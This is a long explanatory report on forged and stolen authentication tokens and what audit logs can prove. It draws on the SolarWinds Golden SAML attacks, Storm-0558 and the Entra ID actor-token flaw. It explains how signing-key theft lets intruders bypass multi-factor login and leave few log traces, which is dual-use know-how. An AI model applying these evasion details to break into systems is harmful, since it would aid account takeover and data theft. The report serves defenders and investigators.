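# Forged authentication tokens: what audit logs prove when an intruder holds the signing key

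## How signed login tokens work and what audit logs record

An authentication token is a signed statement of who is making a request and what that person or program may do. Organisations use tokens so that staff can log in once and then open their mail, file stores and other applications without a separate password for each. An identity provider checks the login and issues a token signed with a secret signing key. A service, such as a mail server or a file store, relies on that signature when it accepts the token and grants access.

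Anyone who obtains the signing key can make tokens that services accept as genuine. The audit log, a system's running record of who did what, then lists the intruder's actions under an authorised user's name. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likens failing to protect the key to giving attackers the "keys to the kingdom". Intruders forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020 and again in 2023, when a group Microsoft tracked as Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service.

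### One login, step by step

Suppose an employee named Okafor wants a file from her company's file store, which she reaches through a research portal in her browser. The steps below follow the typical sequence that Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe, adapted to her case.

A user asks the file store for a file. The file store doesn't hold her password, so it redirects her browser to the company's identity provider. The identity provider looks up how strong a login the file store requires and prompts her for the credentials, such as a password and a code from her phone. Once she supplies them, it issues a signed token to the portal in her browser. The portal passes the token to the file store, which verifies it and then checks its own rules on which accounts may open which folders. If the rules allow it, she gets the file.

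The password and the code went only to the identity provider. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) sets the US government's requirements for this kind of login, called federation, and defines it as authenticating a user to a service without the service directly verifying the user's credentials. The file store gets all its information about Okafor's login from the token.

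NIST requires a token to identify its issuer and its audience, which is the service meant to accept it. The token must also carry its time of issue, a validity period, its own identifier, the time the user last authenticated, and a signature. In most cases it also identifies the user. When the service receives the token, it must check that the signature is valid and belongs to the expected identity provider, that the validity period has not ended, that the token is meant for this service, and that nobody has already presented it there. If the service included a random value in its login request, the token must contain the same value. The service can make all these checks with only the token, its own clock, its record of recent requests and the identity provider's public key.

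### What the signature proves

A public-key signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The signer computes the signature from the token's text and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. If someone alters a single character of the token after signing, the check fails. In a login system, the identity provider keeps the private key, called the signing key, secret. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, describes how the provider can publish the public key at a fixed web address, where services fetch it and any replacement.

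NIST also permits the identity provider and the service to share one secret key that both creates and verifies signatures. The drawback is that any system that can verify a signature can also create one. With a key pair, an intruder who steals the service's copy of the public key can't use it to sign tokens.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact text. To conclude that the identity provider issued the token, the service must assume that no one else has the key, which the signature cannot confirm. Microsoft (2023) explains in its technical account of Storm-0558 that services trust any request whose signature the published key validates, so an actor with the private key can create false tokens that those services accept.

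Some services check each login with a central server that holds the status of every active session, a design Galluzzo and Regenscheid call a stateful architecture. Administrators can end a session there immediately, and the design has a reputation for better security. But it has historically seemed too slow for large, decentralised systems, and it does not usually work across organisational boundaries. In a stateless architecture, the signed token contains everything the service needs, so the service does not have to contact the identity provider. This design handles huge numbers of requests and lets one organisation accept another's logins. Galluzzo and Regenscheid name one drawback, that a token is hard to revoke before it expires. A second drawback matters more here, because the service has no routine reason to compare the token with the identity provider's own list of what it issued.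 Many enterprises use both designs or a mixture.

A compromise is to make the token an unguessable string that refers to information held elsewhere. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, allows this and notes that resolving the reference may take an extra exchange with the issuer.

### Bearer tokens

In the same standard, Jones and Hardt define the bearer token, the kind most of this report concerns. Anyone who holds one can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A cinema ticket works the same way, in that the usher checks that it is good for tonight's showing but doesn't ask who bought it.

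So the file store in the example checks the token, but not whether Okafor is the person using it. According to NIST, an attacker who can "capture or manufacture" a valid token for a user, and get the service to accept it, can impersonate that user. An attacker captures a token by stealing one that the identity provider properly issued, and manufactures one by forging a token that the provider never issued. NIST adds that having a token is not always enough, because a service can impose further controls on how a token reaches it.

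### SAML, OpenID Connect and service accounts

Much of this traffic uses one of two standards. SAML, the Security Assertion Markup Language, is a format for signed login statements, called assertions. An organisation can use it to give staff a single login across many services. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intrusion techniques, gives the default lifetime of a SAML token as one hour. The other standard, OpenID Connect, does a similar job. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* defines it as "a simple identity layer" on top of OAuth 2.0, the framework through which programs obtain limited access to a user's data.

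Systems often combine several kinds of token. An identity token describes the user and the login. An access token grants access to a particular service and may contain little more than a user identifier. A refresh token is used to get new tokens when old ones expire. Okafor's portal, for example, might receive an identity token first and exchange it for an access token to the file store. In this report, "token" means any of these unless the difference affects the evidence.

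Software can also log in, using a service account. Examples include a nightly backup program and the program that loads files onto a server. The software goes through the same sequence as a person, but authenticates with a machine credential instead of a typed password. The account's name in a log identifies a program at best, so finding the person who started the program takes further evidence.

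### The two records

When Okafor logs in, the identity provider issues a token and writes an issuance record. The file store writes an access record when it lets her account read a file. Real logs vary by product and hold many more fields than the invented example below. In the example, the file she reads is one part of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the full set of weights can run the model.

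| Field | Issuance record (identity provider) | Access record (file store) | Where the file store got its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | okafor | okafor | Copied from the token |
| Time | 09:02:11 | 09:41:07 | Observed: the file store's own clock |
| Network address | 198.51.100.23 | 198.51.100.23 | Observed: the address that the connection came from |
| Application | research portal | research portal | Copied from the token |
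| Object read | none | weights/part-014 | Observed: the file that it sent |

The identity provider recorded "okafor" after someone presented her password and code. The file store recorded "okafor" because the token contained that name, so its account field mostly repeats the token rather than independently confirming who logged in. NIST gives the example of a service that keeps a user's identifier in its access and audit logs even after closing the account. In NIST's scheme, the identifier combines a label for the user with a label for the identity provider, because two providers might assign the same label to different people. Both labels normally come from the token.

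The object read has a much firmer basis. The file store located the file and sent it, and it did not need the token to know which file that was. The time is nearly as good, depending only on an accurate clock. (The time of issue and the time of the user's last login are another matter: both are inside the token, so a service that logs them is copying again.)

The network address is a real observation, but it identifies only the last machine in the chain, which may be a relay. Microsoft found that Storm-0558 used proxy servers for significant parts of its campaign and noted that this complicated both detection and attribution (determining who was behind an action). A change of address alone also means little, since a laptop's address changes when it moves from office wifi to a phone connection.

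The source of the application field depends on the service's design. In the example, the file store copies from the token the name of the program that requested it. Other services log the description that a browser sends of itself with each request. The sender supplies this description and can write anything in it. Some of the requests that Microsoft recorded from Storm-0558's scripts carried the descriptions of ordinary Chrome and Edge browsers.

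Okafor's read came almost forty minutes after the identity provider issued her token. This delay can occur because a service that accepts a token commonly opens its own session. NIST treats the two as independent, and in most cases the session far outlives the token. A token valid for five minutes can therefore start a session that lasts all afternoon, and one issuance record may correspond to hundreds of access records, all carrying the account name that the service took from the token when the session began. If a program presents an access token with every request, the service can read the name afresh each time, though from the same token.

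The identity provider keeps sessions too. If Okafor logs in at 9:00 and opens a second service at 9:30, the identity provider can issue another token without asking for her password again, and that token will show that she last authenticated at 9:00. So even a genuine issuance record doesn't always mean that someone typed a password at that time.

The two records may also belong to different organisations. In Galluzzo and Regenscheid's example of a cloud-hosted application, the cloud provider issues and signs the tokens and keeps the infrastructure logs, while the customer manages the application's logs. A customer who finds a strange access record may have to ask the provider whether a matching issuance record exists. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, in many real cases of token compromise the only way to detect it was to analyse account activity and log data from the cloud provider.

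The account name in an access record is normally good evidence because Okafor authenticated, the identity provider issued a token in her name, and the file store copied that name into its log. If someone else holds the signing key and forges a token, the first two steps never happen, but the file store still logs her name. Galluzzo told Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with. If a company finds "okafor" in the access records for every part of its model's weights, and someone else may hold the key, the name alone doesn't establish whether to suspect Okafor, someone using her account, or someone who has never accessed it.

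## What a log entry naming a user proves, and how forgery differs from theft

Suppose the file store's log contains an entry with the account "okafor", the file weights/part-014 and the time 09:41:07. An investigator will naturally conclude that Okafor read that part of the model at that time. The conclusion needs six premises:

1. The record is intact: nobody has altered, removed or invented entries.
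2. The file store checked the token correctly.
3. Only the identity provider held the signing key.
4. The identity provider issued the token only after Okafor logged in.
5. The token stayed with Okafor.
6. Okafor made the request herself, rather than software acting in her name.

If all six are true, Okafor read the file. If any is false, she may still have read it, but the entry doesn't prove it. The company can test the first two by examining the file store and its log. The other four concern the identity provider, its key and events on Okafor's side of the connection, about which the file store holds no independent evidence.

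### "Says" and "speaks for"

The formal version of this inference is older than today's login standards. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a logic for working out who is responsible for a request that reaches a computer. It deals with principals and statements. A principal is any possible source of a statement, such as a person, a machine, a group, a network address or an encryption key. Requests count as statements too. The logic has two basic expressions:

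- **A says s**: the principal A makes the statement s.
- **A speaks for B**, written A ⇒ B: if A says something, we can believe that B says the same thing.

A person can make a statement to a computer only through a channel, such as a keyboard line, a network connection or a key whose signatures the computer can check. The file store therefore has to determine whether the channel that carried a request speaks for Okafor. It does this mainly by applying the handoff rule, which states that if a principal that already speaks for Okafor says that a channel speaks for her, then that channel does speak for her.

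In the table below, K is the identity provider's key, P is the identity provider, U is Okafor, C is the connection to the file store, and s is the request to read the file.

| Step | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| K ⇒ P | Whatever the key signs, the identity provider says | Assumption |
| P ⇒ U | The identity provider can speak for Okafor | Assumption |
| K says (C ⇒ U) | A signed token states that this connection speaks for Okafor | The file store's check of the token |
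| C says s | The request arrived on this connection | The file store's observation |
| C ⇒ U | The connection speaks for Okafor | Handoff rule |
| U says s | Okafor asks for the file | Meaning of "speaks for" |

The file store then checks that Okafor's account may open the file, sends it, and writes the log entry shown in the last line of the table. The access record contains the conclusion but neither of the assumptions behind it. In Okafor's case, the record also has no field for the token or its signature, so nobody can recheck them later.

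Lampson and colleagues write that "A says s" means we can proceed as though A had uttered s. It does not quite mean that A did, since A "may not be present and may never have seen *s*". Similarly, an access record shows that the file store proceeded as though Okafor had made the request.

We can assume that the identity provider speaks for Okafor, even though she never agreed to let it read files for her. If the file store accepts the provider's word on which connections are hers, the provider could name a connection of its own and act as her, or as any other user whose logins it handles. Lampson and colleagues anticipate the objection that this assumption is too strong when they discuss a central authority that vouches for everyone's keys.

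The assumption about the key is more fragile. In the logic, a public key "speaks for" whoever knows the matching private key, but no proof can establish that only the identity provider knows it. Lampson and colleagues assume a similar claim about keys in their own system, because it depends on the strength of the encryption and on prudent behaviour by the machines at both ends.

Their logic yields a proof for every decision to grant access, and they also proposed writing the whole proof into the audit trail, storing repeated steps only once to save space. A log of proofs still wouldn't reveal a stolen key, because "K speaks for P" would appear in it as an assumption whether or not it was true. But the log would show which key each entry relied on, so a company that later learned of a theft could find every affected entry. Microsoft did something similar in 2023, when it used the key that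 Storm-0558 had stolen to search for the group's activity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, reported this in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

### How the premises have failed

An investigator needs an intact log, because an intruder who can edit it can put any name in it. Even a log that nobody has tampered with can mislead if it is incomplete. In 2023 the US Commerce Department wanted to know what Storm-0558 had read in its mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft could not supply the earlier records of mailbox reads, because the department had lacked a premium licence and Microsoft had never collected them. Microsoft first dated the intruder's access to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed access from 6 June. Gaps like this stop an investigator from concluding that nothing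 else happened, though they don't make the surviving entries false.

A service can check a token incorrectly even when the cryptography works. A SAML token is a document made of nested, labelled parts, and its signature points to the part it covers. In many products, one module verifies the signature and another reads the user's name. *On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, USENIX Security 2012) notes that the two modules typically share only whether the signature is valid. This allows an attack called signature wrapping, in which the attacker takes a document with a genuine signature, moves the signed part and adds an unsigned part with someone else's name. The first module verifies the signed part and reports a valid signature, but the second reads the name from the unsigned part.

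Somorovsky and colleagues found critical flaws of this type in 11 of the 14 SAML systems they examined, including Salesforce's and an IBM security appliance. An attacker needed only one signed document, even an expired one, and could get it by registering as an ordinary user. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors and in many cases helped fix them.

The problem persisted after those repairs. *The Fragile Lock*, from the web-security company PortSwigger, describes new variants that worked against widely used SAML libraries, one of which had recently been patched against an earlier wrapping attack. In December 2025 the security company Fortinet disclosed that its firewalls and several other products could accept a crafted SAML message as a valid administrator login, and intruders began using the flaw within days.

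Kerberos, the login system of most corporate Windows networks, calls its tokens tickets. A user first gets a ticket from an authentication server and then exchanges it for tickets to particular services. In a golden-ticket attack, an intruder steals the secret key that protects the first kind of ticket and makes tickets for any account in the network. Lampson and colleagues showed that their logic also covers Kerberos, with the authentication server as the authority that can speak for everyone. Kerberos uses shared keys, and in the logic a shared key speaks for everyone who knows it, so the intruder's tickets carry the same authority as the server's. Golden SAML, used in the SolarWinds campaign, applies the same idea to SAML tokens.

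An intruder who controls the identity provider can misuse its signing key without stealing it. In August 2022 Microsoft reported on MagicWeb, a malicious component that the group behind the SolarWinds campaign had installed on a customer's identity provider. It let the intruders change the statements in tokens as the server produced them, so the server could use its real key to sign a token that no proper login supported. MITRE describes a related method, in which an intruder with enough administrative rights adds their own server as a trusted identity provider. Services then accept tokens signed with the intruder's key because they are configured to trust that server.

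Lampson and colleagues warn against statements of the form "the channel that carries this message speaks for A", because someone can copy the message to another channel. A bearer token is a statement of this form, so a thief can use a copy of it. In 2021, two years before it attacked Microsoft's email service, Storm-0558 captured an engineer's token and replayed it to authenticate as the engineer on Microsoft's corporate network. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought that company in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, which worked on the compromised device.

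Intruders also steal tokens from software. In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales-chat program owned by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. Salesforce's checks accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

### Forged, stolen and wrongly accepted tokens

Besides forged and stolen tokens, there are tokens that a correct check would have rejected, such as those made by signature wrapping.

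| Token | Did the identity provider issue it? | Would a correct check accept it? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | Yes | Yes | Someone other than its holder used it |
| Forged with the signing key | No | Yes | Someone other than the identity provider had the key |
| Wrongly accepted | Not with the content, or for the place, that the service assumed | No | The service made a faulty check |

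Some tokens don't fit neatly into these rows. A token from an identity provider under MagicWeb's control comes from the real provider and passes a correct check, but the login behind it never took place. The tokens that Storm-0558 used in 2023 fit two rows. The group forged them with a Microsoft key meant for consumer accounts, and the tokens opened business mailboxes only because the mail service failed to reject that key.

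All these tokens can produce the same access record, with Okafor's account, a file and a time, but the attacks require different responses. After a theft, the company looks for the device or program that leaked the token and ends the user's sessions. Neither step stops a forger, who can make another token in another name until the company replaces the key. After a wrapping attack, the company has to repair the service's software.

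Britain's National Cyber Security Centre faced this ambiguity in 2023. Following Microsoft's initial advice, it suspected that Storm-0558 was stealing tokens from victims' devices, particularly those running Apple's iOS. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the centre spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many devices as possible, but the theory proved fruitless. The intruder was forging the tokens, so none had been stolen from the devices.

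The name in the entry also helps to locate the leak if the token was stolen, but not if it was forged. A stolen token issued to Okafor came from her, her device or some program that handled it. A forger can choose any account and, according to MITRE, can also give a SAML token any permissions and any lifetime. Her name then shows only whom the intruder chose to impersonate, perhaps because her account could open the right folder. She may have had no contact with the intruder.

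### The Entra ID actor-token flaw

Some programs are meant to act in a user's name, and a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID showed how dangerous this can be when a check fails. Entra ID is an identity provider for organisations, each of which has its own directory, called a tenant. In September 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema showed in *One Token to rule them all* that a token from his own test tenant could have made him an administrator in almost any other tenant. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-55241, and the technology news site The Stack gave its severity as 9 on a standard ten-point scale.

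When Exchange, Microsoft's email service, needs something from another service on a user's behalf, it can request an "actor token", which certifies that Exchange may impersonate users. Exchange puts this token inside a second one that identifies the user. Entra ID signs the actor token, but nobody signs the outer one, so Exchange can fill in any user without asking Entra ID again. Administrators can't revoke an actor token during the 24 hours it lasts, and it bypasses the access rules they set for ordinary logins.

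Lampson and colleagues have a notation for software that acts on a person's behalf. They write "BurrowsWS for Burrows" for a workstation acting for a user named Burrows, which distinguishes the machine from the person. A log that shortens this to "Burrows" no longer shows that a machine made the request.

The flaw was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface through which programs read and change a tenant's directory. It failed to check properly which tenant an actor token came from. Mollema discovered this when he changed the tenant in a test token. He expected a refusal, but the interface replied that the user didn't exist, which suggested that it had accepted the token. When he tried again with the identifier of a real user in that tenant, he got the data. He did this without stealing a key, using a genuine actor token that the service accepted for the wrong tenant.

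An attacker who had found the flaw first would have left the following evidence, going by Mollema's account.

| Intruder's action | What the victim's logs would have shown |
|---|---|
| Getting an actor token | Nothing. Issuing one created no log entry, and any entry would have been in the intruder's own tenant |
| Filling in a user's identity | Nothing. Entra ID took no part in this step |
| Reading the directory, including personal details, security policies and disk-recovery keys | Nothing. Azure AD Graph had no log of individual requests, apart from a very limited preview |
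| Changing the directory as an administrator | Usually an audit entry, with the administrator's account name and Exchange's display name |

An administrator who didn't know about actor tokens would probably have taken the last kind of entry for a colleague's work. Mollema published a search that helps defenders find such entries by looking for a mismatch between a person's account name and a program's display name. Innocent operations can produce the same mismatch, because Exchange uses actor tokens to create certain groups for users. His search therefore excludes changes to groups, so it would miss a malicious change to one. It would also miss later activity by an intruder who had created a new account and logged in to it, because the identity provider would have issued those tokens normally.

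Mollema reports that Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry. This is some reassurance, but its strength depends on how much traffic the telemetry covered and how far back it went. Customers could search their own audit logs for suspicious changes, but they had no record of reads to search.

Mollema told Microsoft about the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a worldwide fix in place on 17 July. In its public notice on 4 September, Microsoft said that customers did not have to do anything to resolve the vulnerability, SecurityWeek reported. That was correct about the repair, but customers could not tell from their own logs whether anyone had read their directories before the fix.

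### What and when

Forgery makes the account name in a log entry unreliable, but the file and time can still be reliable, because the file store takes the name from the token and observes the file and time itself. In the logic, the arrival of a request on connection C is an observation, while attributing that request to Okafor relies on the assumption that only the identity provider has the key.

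Even if an intruder may have the key, Okafor's entry is still evidence that *someone* with an acceptable token obtained part 14 of the weights at 09:41. From it, the company knows which file it must treat as exposed and what time to check in other records, such as door logs or the history of Okafor's laptop.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested whether the hacking group Storm-0558 would have left evidence in the logs when it used forged tokens to read email. CISA couldn't reproduce the forgery without the stolen key, so it generated tokens through Microsoft's web mail and used them to fetch messages through the same interface as the group. A later examination of the group's tools confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the forgery. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA concluded that Storm-0558 could not have avoided creating entries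 in the log of mailbox reads. A customer with access to that log could therefore learn which mailboxes the group had opened, even though the tokens authenticated the group as valid users.

This depends on the service recording reads, which Azure AD Graph did not do, and on the customer having the records, which Commerce did not. Even when every entry has the right time, the earliest one may not show when the intrusion began if older logs have been deleted. Storm-0558's first known access was on 15 May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because that date came from logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days.

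An intruder with the signing key can also threaten the log itself. If an administrator can switch off logging or delete entries, the intruder can forge a token in that administrator's name and do the same. The record of what happened and when is then only as safe as the log's protection against administrators.

### Whether network addresses and devices restore the name

An entry usually contains more than an account name. If the request came from Okafor's usual network address and laptop, that is some evidence that she made it, and security products use these fields. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1606 Forge Web Credentials*, which scores products against attack techniques, reports that Microsoft's Azure AD Identity Protection can detect risky logins from properties such as address and device, even when the credentials are valid. It scores the product only "partial" against forged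 credentials.

A mismatch in these fields is more informative than a match. If Okafor's reads come from a country she has never visited, the company has reason to doubt that she made them, though she may be travelling or using a relay. A match is weaker evidence that she did make them, because an intruder can arrange one. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 occasionally used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with legitimate activity. Three decades earlier, Lampson and colleagues had listed network addresses among channels that are "not very secure."

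The more likely Okafor is than an intruder to connect from her city, the more strongly a read from there points to her. Suppose 90 per cent of her own reads come from addresses in her city. An intruder who ignores location might appear there 1 per cent of the time, so a read from there would be 90 times as likely from Okafor as from that intruder. An intruder who rents a server in her city would appear there almost every time, so the address would hardly help to tell them apart. The company does not know in advance which sort of intruder it faces.

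An address inside the company's own network is harder to fake because an intruder can't get one by renting a nearby server. But an intruder who controls a machine on that network can use the machine's address. Storm-0558 gained this kind of access in 2021 through the Affirmed Networks engineer's device.

How much a device field proves depends on where the service got it. If the device's name comes from the token, a forger with the signing key can write in the name of Okafor's laptop. A laptop that proves with each request that it holds its own secret key gives much better evidence, but only about the laptop. If an intruder is operating it remotely, the address and device are both correct even though Okafor didn't make the request.

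These fields can be more useful for finding the intruder than for confirming the user's identity. In June 2023 the US government used legal process to obtain a copy of the disk from a rented server the intruder had used. The State Department later found another compromised account by analysing a seized server. Microsoft attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558 after identifying infrastructure associated with the group. An unfamiliar address next to Okafor's name could likewise help her if it leads investigators to a machine that still holds evidence of who used it.

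## The SolarWinds campaign: tokens forged with the victim's own key

In November 2017 the security company CyberArk published *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), which described how an intruder could forge authentication tokens with an organisation's stolen signing key. Reiner named the technique after the golden-ticket attack on Kerberos. Three years later, investigators found that the intruders in the SolarWinds campaign had used the technique to read the email of US government officials.

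Many organisations run their identity provider on their own premises, often with Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS). Cloud services run by other companies accept the SAML tokens it signs. According to Reiner, an intruder with the signing key can enter those services as any user, and in some cases as one who doesn't exist. The intruder can make the tokens without connecting to the victim's network. Neither two-factor login nor changing the impersonated user's password stops the intruder. The key does not renew automatically, so a stolen copy can keep working for a long time.

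Reiner found that Amazon's cloud rejects a SAML token more than five minutes old, whatever validity period is written in it. This stops an intruder from making one long-lived token and using it for months, but not from making a fresh token each time.

### The dispute over whether it is a vulnerability

Every component in a Golden SAML attack works as designed. Reiner wrote that the technique was "not a vulnerability per se". He compared it with the golden ticket attack, which vendors had not treated as a flaw to fix because an attacker first needs administrator control of the network.

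Microsoft took the same position after the SolarWinds campaign, in written answers published in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questions for the Record* (2021). It called Golden SAML a "post-exploit" technique, meaning that the intruder must already have broken into the network and gained an administrator's powers. The company argued that such an intruder has many other ways to take over accounts, so customers should concentrate on keeping intruders out. It denied that anyone had exploited a vulnerability in a Microsoft product but conceded an "inherent weakness" in the SAML standard. *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020), an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), also did not class such techniques as vulnerabilities in the design of SAML or of identity services. But the NSA warned that the security of the arrangement depends on the customer's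 on-premises servers that check logins and sign tokens.

With the signing key, an intruder can use one break-in to gain lasting access as any user. Without the key, an intruder with administrator rights on the company's network could reset Okafor's password and log in as her, but she would be locked out and the identity provider would normally record the login. The key lets the intruder enter her cloud mailbox without changing her password, and do it again months later from another country, after the company has found the break-in and cleaned the machines involved.

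Microsoft's advice about priorities is still reasonable, because an intruder who never reaches the identity provider can't steal its key. But the theft makes the break-in worse. It lets the intruder into systems that the compromised server doesn't run, and the intruder leaves much less evidence there than someone who takes over an account in the usual way.

The label also affects who has to act. Vendors are expected to fix vulnerabilities and tell their customers about them, but dealing with a post-exploit technique is mainly up to the customer. When Senator Ron Wyden asked why Microsoft had not warned customers about Golden SAML, the company replied, in part, that its disclosure rules covered vulnerabilities and that Golden SAML wasn't one.

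### Warnings inside Microsoft

In 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, had raised the problem before CyberArk published it. Harris worked on a team that responded to intrusions at Microsoft's most sensitive customers. In 2016 he was investigating a break-in at a US technology company, where the intruders had entered the cloud and left little trace. After months of research he identified the weakness in how AD FS used SAML.

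By Harris's account, he took this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need repair. The centre declined to act because an attacker would first need access to a server on the customer's premises. Its staff regarded gaining that access as crossing the "security boundary" and didn't count the later move into the cloud as crossing another one. Harris thought this made no sense, since Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data. If he was right, an attacker who broke into a customer's own server could also reach the customer's data in the cloud.

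Harris then proposed that customers temporarily turn off the feature that let them log in once for both local and cloud systems. He says a product manager objected that a public warning would alert attackers. The manager also feared that the change would inconvenience federal employees, who logged in with smart cards, and hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a large Pentagon contract. Harris recalled hearing that it was "a business decision, not a technical one."

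Much of this account rests on Harris's memory, and he now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor of Microsoft. But three former colleagues, who spoke anonymously, remembered him complaining about the decision at the time. An official at the New York Police Department confirmed meeting Harris about the weakness, and Harris says the department turned the feature off on his advice. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings and said its assessment had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus."

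CyberArk's account gives some support to that last claim. The company told ProPublica that when it described the attack to a private group of about ten researchers before publication, the others were dismissive. But the risk was not a secret. Wyden quoted a senior Microsoft employee who had written in 2015 that anyone who obtained the token-signing certificate "could easily impersonate your ADFS server." In March 2019 two researchers from the security company Mandiant demonstrated an attack on AD FS at a conference in Germany, after notifying Microsoft. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, once the SolarWinds campaign was public, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the same login feature.

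Microsoft told the Senate that it first learned of Golden SAML from CyberArk's publication, at the same time as everyone else. If Harris is right, Microsoft's response centre had heard about the weakness earlier.

Microsoft also told the senators that it knew of no use of Golden SAML in a real attack before SolarWinds. *A Golden SAML Journey*, an article by LaFerrera from the log-analysis company Splunk, also calls the campaign the first recorded use. But Vumetric's *NSA warns of hackers forging cloud authentication information* (2020), a short news digest, dates the techniques in the NSA advisory to at least 2017. It gives no example, and the date may refer to when the method became known, since CyberArk published it that year. The lack of earlier sightings is weak evidence about whether the method was used before SolarWinds, because few organisations were looking for an attack that leaves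 so few traces.

### From the Orion update to the mailbox

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020) explains that administrators commonly give Orion wide privileges for this purpose, which makes it a valuable target. The intruders added malicious code to Orion before SolarWinds signed and released it. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* records that the US and UK governments attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in April 2021.

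FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, published the first detailed analysis, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, on 13 December 2020. FireEye reported that several altered updates received SolarWinds' digital signature between March and May 2020 and appeared on its download site. SolarWinds had unknowingly signed the intruders' code, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

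After installation, the code waited up to two weeks. It then looked up an internet address containing an encoded form of the victim's network name, so the intruders could tell which organisation they had reached. They could reply by telling the code to shut down or by directing it to a second server for further commands. CISA therefore told organisations that the first contact alone did not prove the intruders had used the backdoor against them. A reply directing the code to a second server was a much stronger sign that they had.

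Inside the networks they chose, the intruders sought higher privileges. Microsoft describes how they used administrator permissions to reach an organisation's SAML token-signing certificate. A certificate contains only the public key, but documents from the time often use the word to include the matching private key, which the intruder needs to forge tokens. The intruders stole this key from the victim's own on-premises systems, where the cloud provider could not routinely see the theft.

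The intruders could then make what CISA calls "unauthorized but valid tokens" and present them to any service that trusted the victim's identity provider. CISA lists hosted email, file storage, travel booking and timecards among these services. The intruders were particularly interested in email, which they collected through the interfaces that ordinary programs use. They targeted the accounts of important staff, including those responsible for IT and incident response. Because the intruders might read emails about the intrusion, CISA advised organisations to plan other ways to discuss it.

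Microsoft reported that it had detected unusual SAML tokens arriving at its cloud in some affected organisations. The tokens were signed with the customers' own certificates. Microsoft concluded that the certificates might have been compromised and that an attacker could be using them to forge tokens.

The intruders also disguised other fields in the logs. FireEye found that they connected mainly from IP addresses in the victim's country and gave their servers names copied from machines on the victim's network. They removed their backdoors once they had a legitimate means of remote access. An investigator who arrived after that might find only what looked like ordinary remote work.

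### What each log held

If an intruder had used Golden SAML to read Okafor's mail, the evidence would have differed from that of a normal login in only one place, as the table shows.

| Log | After a normal login | After a Golden SAML login |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, on the company's premises | A login by okafor and an issued token | Nothing that matches |
| Cloud service, sign-ins | A successful sign-in by okafor | A successful sign-in by okafor |
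| Cloud service, mail reads | Messages read by okafor, if the service recorded reads | The same |

LaFerrera explains that the first log has no match because the forger logs in without going through the identity provider. CISA officials, quoted by HealthITSecurity, warned that intruders could present forged claims to services "without having those claims checked against the identity provider".

Neither log looked suspicious alone. An employee on holiday leaves the same silence in the identity provider's log as a forged login does. Someone had to compare it with the cloud provider's log, and this only works if the identity provider was recording logins in the first place. LaFerrera notes that AD FS did not record several of the relevant events by default. (A later section deals with how to match the records.)

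According to CISA, Microsoft did not log individual access to mail at every licence level, so some customers could have had a record of the sign-in but not of the messages read. Even where the logs were complete, the activity could still look normal. CISA suggested looking for actions outside a user's usual duties, such as a human resources account opening a database of cyber threats.

### Why multi-factor login did not help

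Only the identity provider asks for the second factor, such as a code from a phone. A forger skips that step and can state in the token that the user completed it. Harris told ProPublica that he understood this only in 2018, when a colleague sketched the bypass on a napkin at a conference in Orlando. The two realised that adding more login steps would not help, because a forged token bypasses them all.

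Microsoft put multi-factor login first in its list of protections when it answered the Senate. CISA found that in some cases the intruders had first got in by guessing passwords, or by trying common passwords against many accounts. A second factor can stop such attacks on the accounts through which an intruder might reach the signing key, but it no longer protects the cloud services once the intruder has the key.

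### How many victims, and how many forged tokens

Far more organisations received the altered update than the intruders pursued. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020 that it believed fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed it. CyberScoop reported that the intruders breached nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, told Congress that the altered software had led to breaches at "dozens" of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable (*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, 2021). These figures are not all counts of the same thing. ProPublica quotes the acting director of CISA as saying that nearly a third of the campaign's victims had never used SolarWinds software.

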